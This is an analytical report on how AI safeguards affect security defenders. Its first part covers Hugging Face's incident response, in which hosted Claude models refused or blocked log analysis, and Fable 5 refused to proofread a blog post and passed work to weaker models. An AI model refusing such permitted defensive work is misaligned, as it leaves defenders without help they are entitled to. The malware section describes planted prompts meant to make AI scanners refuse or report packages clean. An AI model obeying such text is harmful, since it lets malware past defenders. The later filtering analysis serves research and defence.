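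The agent ran its command and control (C2) through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and Hugging Face datasets, so a search for suspicious domains would not have been enough. The agent also split, scrambled and compressed its messages. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders found after reproducing the agent's key. The responders therefore needed a model that would read attack payloads and work out how to decode them, which is the part of an investigation that most resembles an attacker's own work.

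The logs also contained attack code unrelated to Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, says that scattered code from the benchmark was indistinguishable from real rootkits (malware that hides deep inside a system), and that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A criminal may have been able to use some of this code. If so, flagging it would be a false positive only if the classifier is meant to assess purpose rather than content.

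### What Hugging Face disclosed and what it left out

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it had started the log analysis with "frontier models behind commercial APIs" and that this "did not work". The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of command and control (C2), and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company did not name the models or their providers, and it did not give the prompts or the number of requests submitted or blocked.

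The timeline filled one of these gaps. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work", Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Some of the work must have gone through, then, which the first account did not make clear. noze adds Hugging Face's explanation that the guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a self-published article drafted with Claude, mentions a screenshot of an API error in the timeline. Such an error would suggest that a safety classifier stopped the requests, rather than the model writing a refusal itself. None of these accounts gives the version of Opus.

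The figure of 17,000 events is the size of the log, not the number of blocked requests. Responders could have sent one event per request or several hundred, and a larger batch is more likely to contain an event that triggers a flag. If a classifier would flag a random 1% of events when checked individually, about 10% of ten-event requests and 63% of hundred-event requests would contain at least one such event. The true percentages would be lower because real attack events cluster, but "a large part" is still consistent with a classifier that flags only a small share of the log. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from the incident without the number of requests.

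The incident supports the suspicion that raw evidence is refused or blocked more often than questions about it. Models refused no log-analysis questions in the student competition study and few investigation runs in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, but neither involved pasting in large volumes of live payloads. Anthropic's published categories count this kind of work as benign, so by that standard most of the blocks were probably false positives.

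The timing may have made the blocking worse, because Hugging Face's responders tried Fable about two weeks after it returned with a stricter classifier. Blocks were later reduced, so the same logs might fare better today. Falling back to Opus, the usual substitute for Fable, would not necessarily have helped in July, because Opus was also among the models that refused.

In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco, a security specialist at Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, writes that the change of model delayed the response. That is likely, but Hugging Face has not said how long the delay was. The log it analysed runs to the end of the attack, so at least some of the analysis came after the company had cut the agent off. A delay at that stage is still serious if stolen credentials remain valid.

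### Replies from the providers

Forlini's article on the timeline includes no reply from Anthropic, but the company had already explained its policy in a 30 June statement on its safety margin. The Stack pointed to that statement when it reported on the incident, before anyone had named the models.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. This gives Hugging Face another option in a future incident, but it cannot lift a block on Claude. The published accounts of the timeline do not list any OpenAI model among those that refused. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had been unable to turn to OpenAI's models for help. He wrote this on 22 July, before the timeline came out, and was guessing which providers were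 involved. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its investigation runs in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, so it might have accepted some of the work.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own infrastructure before an incident.

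*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious payloads, or have their accounts flagged, in the middle of an incident. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restrictions on them, but his complaint about refusals is reasonable.

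### The asymmetry argument

Hugging Face described an "asymmetry problem" in which safeguards on hosted models hindered the defenders while no usage policy constrained the attacker. When it wrote the disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the asymmetry applied in either case.

Bianco argues more generally that security teams face a "safety penalty" whenever a safeguard interrupts legitimate work. Most teams rent the strongest models because they cannot afford to build and run them themselves. Attackers avoid the penalty by using GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or a model with its safety training removed. In Bianco's view, the penalty used to be acceptable because hosted models were far ahead, but open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the safeguards on hosted models have become stricter.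 Bianco concludes that security teams should track how often their models refuse and have either a fallback or a main model that does not refuse.

The Hugging Face intrusion is an odd example of this. The attacker was unrestricted because OpenAI, which owned the models, had switched off their safeguards for a test. A criminal could not ordinarily get GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. OpenAI later concluded in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it. But if the finding is right, a criminal who rented the same model would have had a harder time than the test agents did.

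Defenders can also choose their models, as Hugging Face showed. Its responders decoded the payloads with a compressed build of GLM-5.2 and kept the stolen credentials in the logs on the company's own systems, which no hosted model would have allowed. Bianco replies that Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for a living and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. That is a good argument for preparing early but a weaker one for removing safeguards, since a team that has tested a local model in advance has much the same choice of models as the attacker. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security managers, says bluntly, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The hardware and staff still cost money, which will be hardest for small organisations.

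Not all attackers use unrestricted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, although open-weight models were available. They presumably thought the hosted models were worth the risk of detection, and losing access must have delayed them at least a little. Bianco mentions state-sponsored groups that moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, which also took time, though perhaps not much.

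Only one of Anthropic's cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation. This low count is weak evidence that the stricter classifiers prevented misuse, because Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of that period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

Safeguards do hinder some attackers, but blocking requests to analyze attack logs seems to add little, because whoever launched an attack already has its commands and payloads and does not need a model to explain them. Blocking still has some benefit. CTech points out that a model that can help a researcher understand an exploit could also help an attacker improve it. Similarly, the Hugging Face responders wanted a list of the access tokens hidden in the logs so that they could revoke them, and a thief who had stolen the same logs would want the same list in order to use the tokens. The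 content of the two requests could be identical, so the developer needs other evidence of who is asking.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, describes a similar dispute over source code. Ng's team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, its open-source agent. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code. But anyone can download OpenWorker's code and claim to have written it, and an attacker would ask for much the same review. The stronger objection to refusing is that an attacker could also get the review from Kimi K3, so the refusal protected OpenWorker only to the extent that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have found more flaws.

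The refusal Willison met is harder to defend. Fable 5 would not proofread the blog post about the incident and passed it to a less capable model. The post mostly quoted and explained statements that Hugging Face, OpenAI and the benchmark's developers had already published, and correcting its spelling would not help an attacker. This is a single case, but the post is much closer to a published threat report than the raw logs were, and proofreading is as harmless as any task a threat analyst might set.

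### Text planted in malware to provoke refusals

Commands and payloads from the agent that attacked Hugging Face triggered safeguards, though the agent is not known to have tried to do this. An attacker who knows that models refuse certain subjects can try to cause a refusal on purpose.

In 2026, the security company ESET found an apparent attempt to stop AI models from examining malware, which Markovic (2026) reported on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had targeted a victim in Ukraine with a malicious script that downloads and installs further malware. The script included a request for help with making a nuclear weapon, written as a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. According to WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article on ESET's news site, the request was likely meant to make a model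 checking the file refuse to continue before it examined the malicious code below.

ESET inferred this purpose from the comment. Neither article identifies a security product that the comment defeated, and the group may not have known whether its target used an AI scanner. A refusal would let the malware through if the scanner treats a missing verdict as a sign that the file is clean. But if the scanner sends every refused file to a human analyst or another detection tool, the comment would draw attention to a script that might otherwise have looked ordinary.

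WeLiveSecurity also describes related tricks in malicious software packages. The security company Socket found fake system instructions and text likely to break a model's content policy placed ahead of the harmful code in one set of packages. Another company, StepSecurity, found a prompt in the same campaign instructing any model that read the file to report the package as clean. In a third case, a package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before it reached the malicious part. Only the policy-breaking text relies on a refusal. A model with no safeguards would be immune to that trick but could still be vulnerable to the other two, so an open-weight fallback solves only part of the problem. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that companies should combine AI analysis with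 other methods, such as running suspicious files in isolation and watching their behaviour.

Planted text might also keep reports of an attack out of training data, though this is an inference and not something ESET reported. Researchers often print parts of a malicious script in their reports, and sample collections may publish the whole file. Both can end up in the text that developers gather to train models. If a developer screens that text with a document classifier, the attacker's comment could push a report that would have scored just below the threshold over it, and the filter would drop the entire report. Even a filter meant to remove material on nuclear weapons could drop a malware report because of a single quoted line.

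How likely this is would depend on the filter's design. One line may hardly change the result if a classifier scores a 3,000-word report as a whole, but it could be enough if the classifier scores short passages separately and removes any document with one passage above the threshold. A well-trained classifier should not flag a bare request that contains no technical information, but simple keyword screens would. Researchers could avoid the risk by describing the planted comment without printing it, but defenders could then not use its exact wording to search for other copies of the malware.

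## Filters that remove hazardous text before training

How a filter selects text for removal determines whether one planted line could get a whole malware report dropped. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described their filter in unusual detail. It removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon, but they say the method could be applied to other subjects, and a developer filtering cyber text could copy most of the steps.

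### How the biology filter worked

The researchers first needed examples of what to remove, so they used WMDP-Bio, a collection of scientific papers that comes with exam questions on subjects such as altering viruses. They treated its 24,453 papers on those subjects as hazardous and another 66,360 on general biology as acceptable. The papers treated as hazardous are fairly harmless themselves and stand in for truly dangerous knowledge.

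The researchers then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from the hazardous papers. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in hazardous papers. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter removed every document with two or more. The two-stage version sent such documents to ModernBERT, a small classifier, which scored them between 0 and 1, and removed those that scored above 0.0105. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

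The strict version would therefore have removed a malware report that contained a planted comment with two listed terms. The two-stage version would probably have scored a report of typical length in one chunk, so a single line would have had less effect on the score.

The researchers trained ModernBERT on 198,184 labelled documents, 67,517 of them labelled hazardous. Most of the hazardous ones were rewrites of the original papers as articles, lectures and exams, which the researchers added because web text takes many forms. They also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had caught. They instructed it to label borderline documents hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. Because the filter was for biology, the acceptable examples included text about offensive hacking, taken from a related collection built to help researchers make models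 forget that subject.

### How often it removed the wrong documents

On test papers and their rewrites, the word list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. O'Brien and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but it follows from these figures and the size of the test set, which had 9,782 hazardous documents and 12,884 acceptable ones:

- hazardous documents flagged: 0.980 × 9,782 ≈ 9,590
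- all documents flagged: 9,590 / 0.583 ≈ 16,450
- acceptable documents flagged: 16,450 − 9,590 = 6,860, or 53% of 12,884

The word list thus caught more than half of the acceptable documents, most of which were general biology.

The strict filter caught a much smaller share of ordinary web text, 8.42% of all documents. Llama checked 74,865 of the web documents that the word list had caught and labelled 8,538 of them, or 11%, as hazardous. If that sample was representative, the strict filter removed about eight acceptable documents for every hazardous one, or roughly 31 million of the 35 million web documents it removed. Its false-positive rate on web text would then have been about 7.5%, one seventh of its rate on the mostly biological test set.

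The researchers give no precision or recall for ModernBERT. They did not evaluate either version on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard, but they write that both probably have high false-positive rates. The table shows how the threshold affected the number of documents removed from the final stage of training, which used 89 million documents and had a larger share of scientific papers than the main stage.

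| Filter | Final-stage documents removed | Share of the word list's catch removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9.36% | 100% |
| Word list, then ModernBERT at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |
| Word list, then ModernBERT at 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |

The lower threshold removed about 2.6 million more documents than the higher one. These extra documents all had top ModernBERT scores between 0.01 and 0.5, so by those scores they were more likely harmless than hazardous.

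O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed. Some were on subjects close to the filter's target, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B and a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. Others had nothing to do with weapons, including a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID had cut short. ModernBERT, the second stage, cleared many of the Stack Exchange questions that the word list had caught, but a much smaller share of the scientific papers and web pages. A second stage built for attack techniques might likewise clear programming questions but still remove threat reports.

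### What the models lost

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on either filtered or unfiltered data, then tested them on hazardous biology. One test was multiple-choice and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other gave the model only the question and measured which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

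| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then two-stage filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage filter throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

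All three filters reduced the models' scores to about chance when the options were hidden. The two-stage filter reduced scores nearly as much as the strict one while keeping more documents, so many of the strict filter's removals added little protection. The differences in general knowledge are small and could be random variation between training runs.

These scores are a poor measure of legitimate biology knowledge. The researchers chose high-school and college biology to test benign knowledge worth keeping, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Wrongly removing papers would probably do the most damage in those two subjects. The finding of no apparent loss applies only to subjects outside biology. A comparable security study would filter out attack techniques and then test the model on everything except incident response.

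In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. It too reported that the models knew less about the harmful subjects but were otherwise no less capable.

### Removing words and keeping the document

In an early 2026 paper, Rathi and Radford measured more directly how much filtering damages knowledge of a related subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, and compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens.

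No large set of texts with every medical word marked existed, so one was generated using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable kind of content. Other language models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

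Running this tool on all the training data would have cost too much. The researchers therefore used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier built on two language models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left. The classifier needs both because a word's meaning may depend on what comes after it. Their example is "virus", which could belong to virology or to computer security.

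They then tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Removal replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original. Loss masking leaves the token in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

Token filtering did less harm to biology because medical and other text were often mixed within the same training document. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical, so removing whole documents also discarded the other half. Many other documents contained a few medical tokens, which a document filter would have to leave in or remove along with the rest of the document.

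In the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token removal also suppressed medical ability far more than document filtering did. After token removal, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions but did not affect scores in other sciences.

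The choice of filter also affected refusals. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more general questions. The model with document filtering refused general questions nearly as often as medical ones. A pretraining filter can therefore contribute to over-refusal when the developer later adds refusal training. The problem was smaller when the researchers trained the models to give a single refusal signal instead of a written sentence.

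Models trained with token filtering could still recognise medical text, but they were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine control within the removed subject. A model trained without attack text might similarly recognise that a question is about hacking but have trouble telling an investigation from an attack. That would make it harder to train the model to refuse attacks and help with investigations.

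They also warn that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the model's behavior matters rather than its knowledge. They still consider filtering the safer option for now, because safeguards added after training are too easy to break.

### The invented report under each filter

Suppose a developer built both kinds of filter for attack techniques and ran them on the invented report about the logistics firm. A security word list would probably include "Spearphishing Attachment" and "Exfiltration", so the document filter would send the report to its classifier. If the report scored above the threshold, the filter would remove all five sentences, including the advice to defenders.

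A token filter might leave something like this:

> In March the group emailed a false invoice to finance staff at a logistics firm, and one employee opened the attachment [...]. The attachment installed a small program, which [...]. The program then contacted updates.example at 192.0.2.10 [...]. Over two days the group [...]. Defenders should search their logs for that domain, that address and the file hash DUMMY-HASH-01, and raise an alert whenever a document viewer starts a command-line program.

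The model could still learn the indicators and one detection rule, but not the scheduled task or the hourly contact, which are the longer-lasting clues.

Loss masking might suit threat reports better than removal. The model would read about the hourly contact while learning to predict the advice at the end, so it could learn how defenders respond to such a pattern without practicing writing the description. Rathi and Radford treat this as a possible weakness, since a model may understand the masked words from their context. Defensive analysts need some of that understanding, though an attacker might be able to use it too.

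Neither method settles what to do with the last sentence. Defenders can learn what to look for from an alert for a document viewer that starts a command-line program, but attackers can learn from the same alert what to avoid. The classifier can only keep or remove those words for both groups.

### Has anyone filtered cyber text?

No developer or study appears to have reported removing cyber text from pretraining data, though some may have done so without disclosing it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none says precisely what it removed, how, or how much.

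The paper's own biology filter accidentally removed at least one text about software protection. The paper reprints it, a Stack Exchange question from a programmer who wanted to obfuscate a company's .NET code to make it harder to reverse-engineer. Malware authors also obfuscate code, but the filter targeted biology, and its classifier was trained on data that included hacking text labelled as acceptable. The filter's threshold was 0.0105, so even a very weak resemblance to the hazardous examples was enough to remove a document.

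Anthropic has tried to limit its models' cyber abilities during training, but has not said that it removed text to do so. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", ITPro reported, which could mean filtering or many other methods. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Leaving out practice tasks does not remove text, so the training data for Opus 5 may still have included many exploits and threat reports.

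Opus 5's cyber performance rose anyway, which Quartz (2026) describes as a by-product of broader improvements. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning them into working exploits, succeeding on 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. The missing practice may well explain the gap, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of it is due to practice.

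### Why security text may be harder to filter

The biology filter relied on experts having already sorted papers into hazardous and acceptable subjects. Some cases were still hard, as the presence of "inactivated vaccine" on the word list shows, but a paper on making a virus more infectious and a paper on plant growth at least differ in subject. In security, an attacker's manual and a defender's report may describe the same command. A hazard filter has to tell them apart, unlike a classifier that only collects security text by topic.

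Under the 40% rule, the contents of the word list would depend heavily on how the developer labels threat reports. Suppose the phrase "lateral movement" appears in 30 attack manuals and 70 threat reports. If the developer labels the reports acceptable, hazardous documents account for 30% of the phrase's appearances and it stays off the list. Labeling the reports hazardous raises the share to 100%, and the phrase goes on the list.

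One possible solution is to label text by intent. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) use intent to sort harmful web pages into "Topical" and "Toxic". Their work covers content such as hate speech and misinformation, where a page that discusses the problem differs from one that adds to it. A similar rule for security text could keep most threat reports in the training data, but it would also keep a well-meant report that prints working malware.

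The source of the dangerous ability also differs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, and fails for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Some security knowledge is precise in this way, such as which group uses which malware. But finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a coding model would want to remove. The results for Opus 5 fit this view, since it became nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws without being trained on cyber tasks. A filter that removed threat reports could therefore deprive analysts of a good deal of background knowledge and take relatively little from attackers. A filter aimed narrowly at exploit code might do better, because Opus 5 fell behind at exploitation.

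Developers could restore some of the lost knowledge for defenders. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model on the dual-use material later fairly efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the model filtered and letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. This should work because filtered models can still use information in a prompt. For threat intelligence, much of that database would consist of reports already on the public web, so an attacker whose model had a search tool could find most of them too.

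## Classifiers built to collect security text

Teams that train security models search large collections of web pages for text about computer security and keep it, whereas a pretraining filter would remove it. There is no published filter for cyber text to study, so these collection tools are the best evidence of how well software recognises the subject and how much text a filter by subject would remove.

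### Keywords and a small classifier at Cisco

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco gathered 5.1 billion tokens of security text to train Foundation-Sec-8B, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. A crawler started from known security sites and collected over 4 TiB of raw data. The researchers first treated a page as relevant if it contained any of about 800 security terms and acronyms. This filter had high recall, but it also flagged many pages unrelated to security.

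They then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of them about security. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite supplied the labels, following an instruction to mark each document as related or unrelated to cybersecurity. On documents held back from training, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines precision and recall in a kind of average that falls sharply if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

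A perfect classifier scores 1. The example classifier that flagged 25 of 120 documents, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, would score 0.67.

A classifier with a high F1 on a test set can still produce mostly false positives on the web if few pages are about security. If Cisco's classifier had equal precision and recall, and half the test documents were about security, it would have wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the other half. At the same false-positive rate, a collection with one security document in 200 would produce about 16 wrong flags for every correct one. Cisco's crawler reduced this problem by starting from security sites and following links only from pages that passed the relevance filter.

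*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a later report from Cisco, shows why keyword lists make so many mistakes. The researchers used 795 terms to search for security prompts in public datasets for training chat models. They stopped counting 17 of the terms, which caused substantial false positives because they have other common meanings. These included "policy", "secure" and "sandbox", and the abbreviations "APT", "DOS" and "C2". The search ignored capitalization, so "an apt remark" would have matched the abbreviation for an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, long-term attacker). APT and C2 are everyday terms in threat reports, so some of the field's most typical terms are also the least reliable for finding security text.

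Many of the remaining matches were wrong too. The researchers passed them to a second classifier, whose estimates imply that only 8,555 of 37,451 matches (23%) in the OpenOrca dataset were about security, compared with 168 of 172 (98%) in the Alpaca dataset. The precision of a keyword list therefore depends heavily on the collection it searches.

### How much of the web is about security?

For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger collection, FineWeb, which is Hugging Face's set of cleaned web pages from 2013 onwards. To find the security pages, they retrained ModernBERT, the small model that was also the second stage of the biology filter. On a validation set of web articles, it had a precision of 93.8%, a recall of 90.2% and an accuracy of 97.3%. These figures imply that about 17% of the articles were about security and that the classifier wrongly flagged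 about 1.2% of the others.

The classifier selected about 125 million of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents, or 0.51%. They contained 89.8 billion tokens, not counting the general text the researchers mixed in later. The researchers give FineWeb's size as roughly 15 trillion tokens in one place and 17.2 trillion in a more detailed count, so the classifier selected either 0.60% or 0.52% of the tokens. They also state a share of 0.77%, which does not follow from either total.

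The corpus they finally used was much smaller. To keep the model from forgetting general knowledge, they added educational web text equal to 30% of the security text. They then removed near-duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens, and trained on the most recent 11.7 billion. Neither token count measures how much security text FineWeb contains.

The 0.5% also includes any pages that the classifier flagged wrongly. Its false-positive rate on ordinary pages must have been lower than the 1.2% measured in validation, because that rate would have produced nearly 300 million wrong flags, more than twice the number of documents it selected. Most web pages are presumably easier to rule out than the validation articles were. But even a false-positive rate of 0.25% would mean that about half the selected documents were not about security.

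In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro trained a classifier to recognize security text. The positive examples were security companies' websites, MITRE pages and threat intelligence collected by Trend Micro's experts, and the negative examples were random FineWeb pages. The classifier gave each FineWeb document a score between 0 and 1, and GPT-4o then checked 50 documents from each range of scores. At higher scores, more than 60% of the documents were about security, but the share fell below half for scores under 0.003, so the researchers set the threshold there.

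| Selection from FineWeb | Tokens selected | Approximate share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RedSage | 89.8 billion | 0.6% |
| PRIMUS, threshold 0.003 | 15.3 billion | 0.1% |
| PRIMUS, threshold 0.9 | 1.21 billion | 0.008% |

The PRIMUS shares are rougher estimates because FineWeb grows over time and Yu and colleagues may have searched a different version. Still, RedSage's selection is nearly six times as large as the larger PRIMUS selection. If RedSage's classifier had the same precision and recall on FineWeb as in validation, about 0.5% of the documents were about security. If only half of the documents it flagged were about security, the share was closer to 0.3%. Many of these documents are copies, and removing near-duplicates reduced the PRIMUS selection from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion.

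FineWeb also leaves out some of the web's security text. Cisco's researchers built their own collection partly because FineWeb's language filter drops pages that score below 0.65 for English. They give the example of a public record of a software flaw that falls below this cutoff, probably because it consists largely of version numbers, package names and links. A well-known quality filter also rejected an ATT&CK page they considered valuable, which explains how attackers can search a Linux computer's memory for passwords and how defenders can set up an alert for programs that do so. These filters select for fluent English and clean formatting, so a developer can lose threat intelligence text without trying to remove anything hazardous.

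### What security corpora include

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues relied less on web searches. Their paper *MiST* (September 2026) describes security models trained on material derived from a small, expert-vetted collection of 64.7 million tokens.

| Source | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|
| Records of software vulnerabilities | 23.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on security | 9.7 |
| Security reports (3,506) | 8.6 |
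| Publications of the standards agency NIST | 7.7 |
| MITRE material | 7.0 |
| Security guides for software platforms | 4.0 |
| MISP Galaxy, a catalogue of attackers and malware | 2.4 |
| Other guidance and examples of software weaknesses | 1.4 |

The researchers used ATT&CK and D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques. They also list Sigma rules, which describe how to spot attacks in logs, and detection rules from Splunk. Another source is Atomic Red Team, a set of small tests that carry out individual ATT&CK techniques so that defenders can check their alerts. Each test contains part of an attack, as does the script for checking the logistics firm's new alert.

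A language model turned this collection into about 936 million tokens of explanations, paraphrases, questions and analyses. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these did better on nearly all the tests than one trained on 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text. Skipping this stage lowered the average score on security tests by 4.8 percentage points and the score for extracting attack techniques by 15.7. Much of the benefit may come from the rewriting, since the raw text included the same expert-vetted collection. But the rewriting needed good sources, and a filter could remove a few thousand reports and catalogue pages from a web dataset without noticeably changing its size.

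The researchers began with 7,916 blog posts and had GPT-5-Mini score each one for how much of it was in English and how closely it concerned threat intelligence. Posts about attackers, malware, vulnerabilities, techniques and indicators of compromise scored highly. The researchers wanted concrete accounts of attacks rather than "high-level or purely defensive commentary", and kept 2,995 posts.

A hazard filter would probably keep the posts that Ovadia and colleagues discarded. General advice to install updates and use strong passwords would pass easily, while a detailed account of an intrusion might not. The four sentences about the attack in the invented report on the logistics firm would help it qualify for MiST's collection, but would also make a hazard filter more likely to remove it.

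Training on this material did not make the models more willing to help attackers in the one standard test the researchers report. On attack requests from Meta's CyberSecEval family, two versions of the 8-billion-parameter MiST model responded safely 85.3% and 89.8% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the model they started from. The test doesn't include benign requests, so the improvement may have come with more false refusals.

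### Recognising a topic and recognising a hazard

None of the researchers tested whether their web classifier could distinguish a threat report from an attack manual. They wanted security text in general, so they had no reason to. Their labels record a document's subject but not what a reader could do with it.

RedSage's labels came from the way internet users had already sorted their own posts and papers. Pelofske, Liebrock and Urias (2021) collected labels of this kind for *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool*. They counted every usable post from 40 security forums on Reddit as security text, and used topic tags to label posts on Stack Exchange. Posts about breaking into a router and about protecting one therefore get the same label if they appear in the same forum. The other projects' labels are no more specific. Gemini labelled Cisco's documents as related or unrelated to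 cybersecurity, and GPT-4o could choose only between "Cybersecurity" and "Other" when it checked the PRIMUS selection.

A classifier that judges text by topic can also collect text that is useless to both attackers and defenders. One example Weerawardhena and colleagues give of the security content they found is a request for a free verse poem about security controls guarding a fortress. The label is correct, since the poem is about security.

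Dividing security into narrower topics would not solve the problem. Cisco's list of ten topics puts malware techniques in the same class as threat intelligence and incident response. Suryanto and colleagues hand-picked sources for their model, RedSage, to learn from, including 8.0 million tokens from ATT&CK and 37.8 million tokens of hacking tutorials, tricks and solutions to hacking challenges.

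Suppose a developer reused such a classifier to remove hazardous text from a collection of 1,000 security documents, of which 50 are attack manuals. If its recall were about 90% on every kind of security document, matching RedSage's overall recall, it would remove 45 manuals and 855 of the other 950 documents. None of these removals would be an error for a topic classifier, since every document is about security, but a hazard filter with these results would have a false-positive rate of 90% and a precision of 5%. The loss would be hard to notice across the whole web, where the same classifier would remove only about 0.5% of all documents.

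Llama Guard 3 has nearly the opposite weakness, because it screens for harm but has no default category for hacking. A developer who wanted to remove attack manuals but keep threat reports would need to identify both the topic and the harm. A topic classifier could select the security documents, as the word list did for biology, and a second classifier could flag the hazardous ones.

The second classifier would need examples labelled by hazard. A developer who labelled all of RedSage's ATT&CK pages acceptable and all of its hacking tutorials hazardous would mislabel some text, because ATT&CK pages sometimes contain attack commands and legitimate security testers learn from tutorials. The classifier might also learn to recognise MITRE's page layout instead of differences in hazard. The developer could build a better set of examples by pairing threat reports with attack manuals on the same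 techniques, taking both from many publishers, and having security experts label the passages that an attacker could use directly.

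## What the measured rates imply for the threat intelligence literature

Nobody has published a false-positive rate for a pretraining filter run on threat reports, so any estimate must rely on related cases. Most of these concern requests to a finished model, but *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a later edition of Meta's security tests, also reports rates for a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. The classifier wrongly blocked 2% of borderline prompts when it checked only the main model's answers and 10% when it also checked the prompts.

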